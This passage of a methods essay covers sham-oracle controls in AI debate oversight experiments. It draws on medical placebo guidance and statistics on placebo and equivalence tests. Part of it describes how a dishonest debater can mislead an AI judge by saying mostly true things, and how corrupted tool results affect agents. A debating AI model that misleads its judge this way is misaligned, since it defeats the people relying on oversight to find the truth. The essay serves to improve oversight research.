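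The placebo feedback in Liang and colleagues' experiment probably affected the two Qwen models differently for another reason. A longer, more structured prompt helps only a model that can follow it, and Qwen2.5 often failed to return tests in the required format. A judge must follow similar instructions to use an oracle, so one that struggles with the format may do worse with a sham oracle even if it would never misread an empty reply.

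An experimenter therefore can't measure the judge-side effect in one model and subtract it from another model's results. Averaging over several judges can also hide the effect, because a rise in one may cancel a fall in another. On the 114 programming problems, placebo feedback lowered Qwen2.5's score by 6.2 points and raised Qwen3.5's by 3.2. The average is a loss of 1.5 points, which is smaller than the change in either model.

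## What a sham comparison can and cannot establish

An experimenter who has error rates for all three arms still needs an argument to get from those numbers to a claim about the oracle. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The sham reproduces the exchange that the judge has with the real oracle.
2. The sham's replies carry no information about which debater is right.
3. The judge gives the sham the same trust and attention as the real oracle.
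4. Therefore, apart from chance, any difference in error between the two arms comes from the content of the real oracle's answers.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it is narrower than it may seem. "Content" covers everything in the replies, including mistakes. To estimate how much harm the exchange does when the answers are real, the experimenter also has to assume that the two effects are additive.

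*Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (2023), a paper on political science methods, warns that an informative placebo test can require strong assumptions, and that similar assumptions would sometimes justify a different procedure that makes the test unnecessary. For example, an experimenter who is confident that a table of answers affects judges only through the facts in it could skip the sham and compare judges with and without the table.

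### Cases that break the premises

Suppose a judge may make up to two queries. After a clear "yes" from the real oracle, it usually gives its verdict, but after "not addressed" it rephrases the question and tries again. If judges average 1.2 queries with the real oracle and 2.0 with the sham, and each query adds 1.5 points of error whatever the reply, the queries add 1.8 points of error in the real arm and 3.0 in the sham arm. The real oracle then appears 1.2 points better only because its exchanges are shorter. Counting the queries, turns and words in each arm would reveal the mismatch.

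If the sham always replies "not addressed" and the judge has one query, the real oracle will sometimes give the same reply as the sham. In those debates the judge reads identical text in both arms, so its verdicts should differ no more than they would between two runs of one arm. A larger difference would mean that the code treats the arms differently in some way the experimenter hasn't noticed.

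Mismatched and poorly monitored controls are common in medicine. *TIDieR-Placebo* (Howick, Webster and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that found 44% of control treatments were inadequately matched to the real ones. *Descriptions of sham acupuncture in randomised controlled trials*, a review of 609 trials, found that none reported how closely practitioners had followed the planned sham.

Panthi and Abdelfattah had to discard a run for a similar reason. They meant to corrupt the results of particular tools, but an audit showed that only 58% of the corruptions reached the right tool, and the logs did not record what the agent had seen. When they repeated the run, they saved every result as delivered. In their placebo experiment, they also checked whether the delayed warnings arrived, and 155 of 159 did.

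The comparison arm in Panthi and Abdelfattah's experiment carried information because its constant warnings included a list of tools. In an audit, they found that one model had completed 14 tasks with constant warnings that it had failed without them. In nine of those tasks, the model first turned to a substitute tool that the warnings had named. Leaving out these nine successes changed the *p*-value from 0.004 to 0.45. Panthi and Abdelfattah had not planned this analysis, so they treated it only as a reason to run the version without the list.

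A first check for leaks in an oracle experiment is to compare how often the sham gave each reply to queries about honest claims and to queries about dishonest ones. The proportions should match. If the replies include reasons, someone who knows the document should also read a sample for facts that could help the judge.

Making the sham more convincing can make it less inert. According to Howick and colleagues, the placebo in some trials of the flu drug oseltamivir contained dehydrocholic acid, presumably to copy the drug's bitter taste. That ingredient can itself upset the stomach, so the trials may have underestimated the drug's side effects. Similarly, random "yes" and "no" replies may be more convincing than a constant "not addressed", but they will cause a judge who believes them to make mistakes.

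If a judge recognizes the sham and goes back to the arguments, the assumption of equal trust fails. Medical researchers can test for this by asking patients which treatment they think they received. Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Vase and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for the development, implementation, and reporting of control interventions*, also advise asking participants how much benefit they expect, before treatment and again after it has started. Their guidance covers physical and psychological therapies, including conversation-based ones, where the control may also have to be a conversation. Few researchers seem to check, as only 96 of the 609 sham acupuncture trials reported any test of whether patients could tell which treatment they had received.

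With an AI judge, the experimenter can ask a copy of the judge such questions after the verdict, so that asking cannot affect the result. It also helps to look at how the judge worked, because scores alone may not show a change in its behavior. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, two weak judges checked much less once a critic was present, but their scores hardly changed.

If the judge in an oracle experiment checks less after real answers than after empty ones, it may have recognized the sham, or a clear "yes" may have persuaded it that no more checking was needed. In the second case, the difference is an effect of the answer and doesn't violate the premise that the judge takes the sham for a real oracle.

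None of the premises requires the oracle's answers to be true, so even a perfect sham would not have exposed the pilot's bugs. To claim that facts helped or hurt, the experimenter has to check a sample of the replies, as the judge received them, against the document. If a random sample of 300 contains no mistakes, the true rate is probably below about 1%.

### Reading the pattern of results

The table gives four patterns with invented error rates. Each pattern has a natural interpretation if the premises hold and at least one other possible explanation if they don't.

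| Pattern | No oracle | Sham | Real | Natural reading | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real better than sham, sham equal to none | 20% | 20% | 15% | The answers help and the exchange does no net harm | The judge saw through the sham, which hid an effect of the exchange |
| Real equal to sham, both better than none | 20% | 16% | 16% | The exchange helps and the answers add nothing | The sham leaked information, or the real oracle was faulty |
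| Sham worse than none, real better than both | 20% | 23% | 17% | The answers help by more than the exchange harms | The judge believed misleading sham replies |
| Real worse than sham, sham worse than none | 20% | 22% | 24% | The exchange and the answers both do harm | The real oracle gave false answers |

The point estimates in the 2026 debate experiment fit the last pattern. The rival explanation remains possible because the team has not published an accuracy figure for the repaired oracle.

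"Better" and "worse" in the table refer to differences that chance is unlikely to explain. Testing each oracle separately against the no-oracle arm doesn't establish a difference between the oracles, because one result can be significant and the other not even when the difference between them is well within chance. The statistician Gelman (2018) criticises a similar habit among economists, who repeat an analysis where no effect should exist, such as in a year without the policy they are studying. They often treat a non-significant result there as support for their main finding.

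In an example from a reader's comment below Gelman's post, the real effect is 2.5 and the placebo effect is 0.5, each with a standard error of 1.0, so only the real effect is significant. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 2.0 has a standard error of about 1.4, and its 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8. The reader thought such a result should still make the main finding more credible, because an analysis of the placebo alone would have led to a different conclusion. That may be fair when the placebo is a general check on a method. In an oracle experiment, however, the difference is the quantity of interest, so its interval matters more than either significance test.

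Gelman also notes that the true effect in a placebo test is rarely exactly zero, so a large enough study would detect it. This may be a problem for economists, who expect their placebo to have no effect, but a sham oracle is meant partly to measure the effect of the exchange itself.

A claim that the real and sham conditions are equal should rest on an equivalence test. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, argue that researchers running placebo tests usually start from the wrong null hypothesis. If they assume there is no difference until the data show one, a small, noisy experiment passes by default. In the final run of the debate project, a margin set in advance made a modest result informative. The team reports on Manifund that the data rule out a 1.5-point rise with one query, the margin it had set, though only for the query filter as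 it actually worked.

### How true answers can mislead

A judge that gives every answer its proper weight will not, on average, do worse with true answers than with empty ones, because it can disregard any answer that doesn't bear on the verdict. A badly chosen question wastes the query, but it makes the judge do worse only if the judge draws a bad inference from the answer.

For example, *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* includes a debate about a blockade. A judge that asked whether the rival state had kept control of the passes could get a correct "yes" and still wrongly conclude that the blockade had weakened its target.

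A careful dishonest debater makes this mistake easier by saying mostly true things. Suppose the oracle correctly confirms 95% of honest debaters' claims and 90% of dishonest debaters' claims, and the judge is equally likely to ask about either side. If the judge backs the debater it asked about after a "yes" and the opponent after any other answer, it will be wrong in 47.5% of debates. A judge with a 5% error rate that follows this rule in one typical debate in ten will see its error rise to about 9%, even though every answer is true. If the oracle confirmed only half of the dishonest debaters' claims, a judge that always followed the rule would still be wrong in 27.5% of debates, compared with 5% on its own.

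An experimenter could test whether bad questions are the main problem by adding an arm in which someone who has read the document writes the query. If error is much lower than with the judge's own queries, the judge was asking about the wrong claims. If it stays high, the judge is probably misusing good answers. The reader's question may itself be a hint, since asking whether the council voted before the strike draws attention to the vote. The arm therefore needs its own sham, with the same question and an empty reply.

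Marcellino doubted that even judges with human levels of ability would be free of such mistakes, but the pilot could not test that.

### Three objections

A developer deciding whether to deploy an oracle needs to know whether judges make fewer mistakes with it. That is the total effect, and measuring it doesn't require a sham. Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues similarly concede that their kind of control for therapies is more useful for finding out how a treatment works than for estimating its effect in ordinary practice.

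The split helps a developer decide what to change. Suppose two oracles each raise error by three points. A sham version of the first also raises error by three points, so better answers would have to offset harm that the answers didn't cause, and the developer should first try a different form of delivery. A sham version of the second does no harm, so the developer should look at the accuracy of the answers and how the judge uses them. The total effect is the same for both oracles, so the developer couldn't tell from it where to start.

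This reply is weaker when experiments are cheap. Early in the debate project, a verdict cost under two cents, so a developer could test a better oracle and a table directly and keep whichever worked. A sham is most valuable when one of the fixes is expensive, for instance when a better oracle means paying human experts to answer.

An oracle that never answers can serve as a control even though nobody would deploy one, just as a placebo pill can even though nobody would prescribe it for its ingredients. The objection that judges would soon learn to ignore such an oracle applies mainly to people who judge many debates and to models that developers train as judges, since other models start each debate with no memory of earlier ones.

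A judge trained with a sham will probably learn to ignore it, so developers should train the judge with the real oracle and introduce the sham only during testing. With human judges, the experimenter could replace the real replies with empty ones in a random tenth of debates, so that the judges form their expectations mostly from real replies. This would make the comparison less precise, because only 300 of 3,000 debates would include a sham. Nobody appears to have tried this design with oracles.

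The third objection, that an average can hide the fact that some judges are helped and others harmed, is largely correct. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, debate had a ten-point advantage over consultancy on COVID-19 claims overall, but the gain was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views on the subject and 4.7 points among sceptics. The first gain was significant at the 1% level and the second was not, but by Gelman's argument this difference in significance doesn't establish that the groups differ.

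Elasky and colleagues found that debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points for three pairs of models and changed it by 1.4 and −0.2 points for the other two. The average gain of nine points is not close to the result for any pair.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different cases. Panthi and Abdelfattah gave an agent 50 retail tasks with order totals that did not add up, and it completed 35 with their warnings and 35 without. It completed nine tasks only with the warnings and nine others only without them. Some of those 18 differences may be due to chance, so an experimenter would need to run the same arm repeatedly to tell how many the warnings caused.

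The average is still valid for a developer who will use the same mix of judges on the same kinds of question. Anyone else needs results for each judge, and those are less precise. With seven equally variable judges whose results vary independently, the interval for one judge is about 2.6 times as wide as the interval for their average. One of the seven may therefore show a striking result by chance.

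### What a report should state

Medical journals have published guidance on describing sham treatments because researchers often leave out the details. Howick and colleagues cite a 2010 review in which only 8.2% of drug trials and 26.7% of other trials described the placebo or sham adequately. They provide a checklist for describing the sham next to the real treatment, item by item. Most of the following list adapts their approach to AI experiments.

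- The exact wording of the sham's replies and the judge's instructions, beside the wording used with the real oracle. Panthi and Abdelfattah print their generic warning in full: "This result may be unreliable; verify it before relying on it." Wording can change results considerably. When Elasky and colleagues gave one judge a simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.
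- Proof that the real oracle worked, including its accuracy on a random sample of replies, who checked them, and whether the judge received the same text that the oracle sent.
- Judge error in every arm, with the number of debates, queries and unreadable verdicts. A rise of two points means something different for a judge that starts at 2% than for one that starts at 20%. The full-document arm belongs here too, since it indicates how much the judge could have gained.
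- The difference between the real and sham arms with its confidence interval, calculated from paired verdicts and allowing for several debates on the same question.
- Results for each judge, with the number of verdicts that changed in each direction as well as the net change.
- The rules fixed before the results came in. These include the margin for calling two arms equal, the treatment of unreadable verdicts, and the conclusion that the experimenter will draw from each pattern. Panthi and Abdelfattah registered such conclusions before testing warnings without the tool list. They also disclosed that they had written the rules for one repeated experiment after seeing results from the discarded run.

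Before the main run, someone should also check that the code follows the registered rules. The debate team had already analysed its results when it discovered that its program had never swapped the answer positions.
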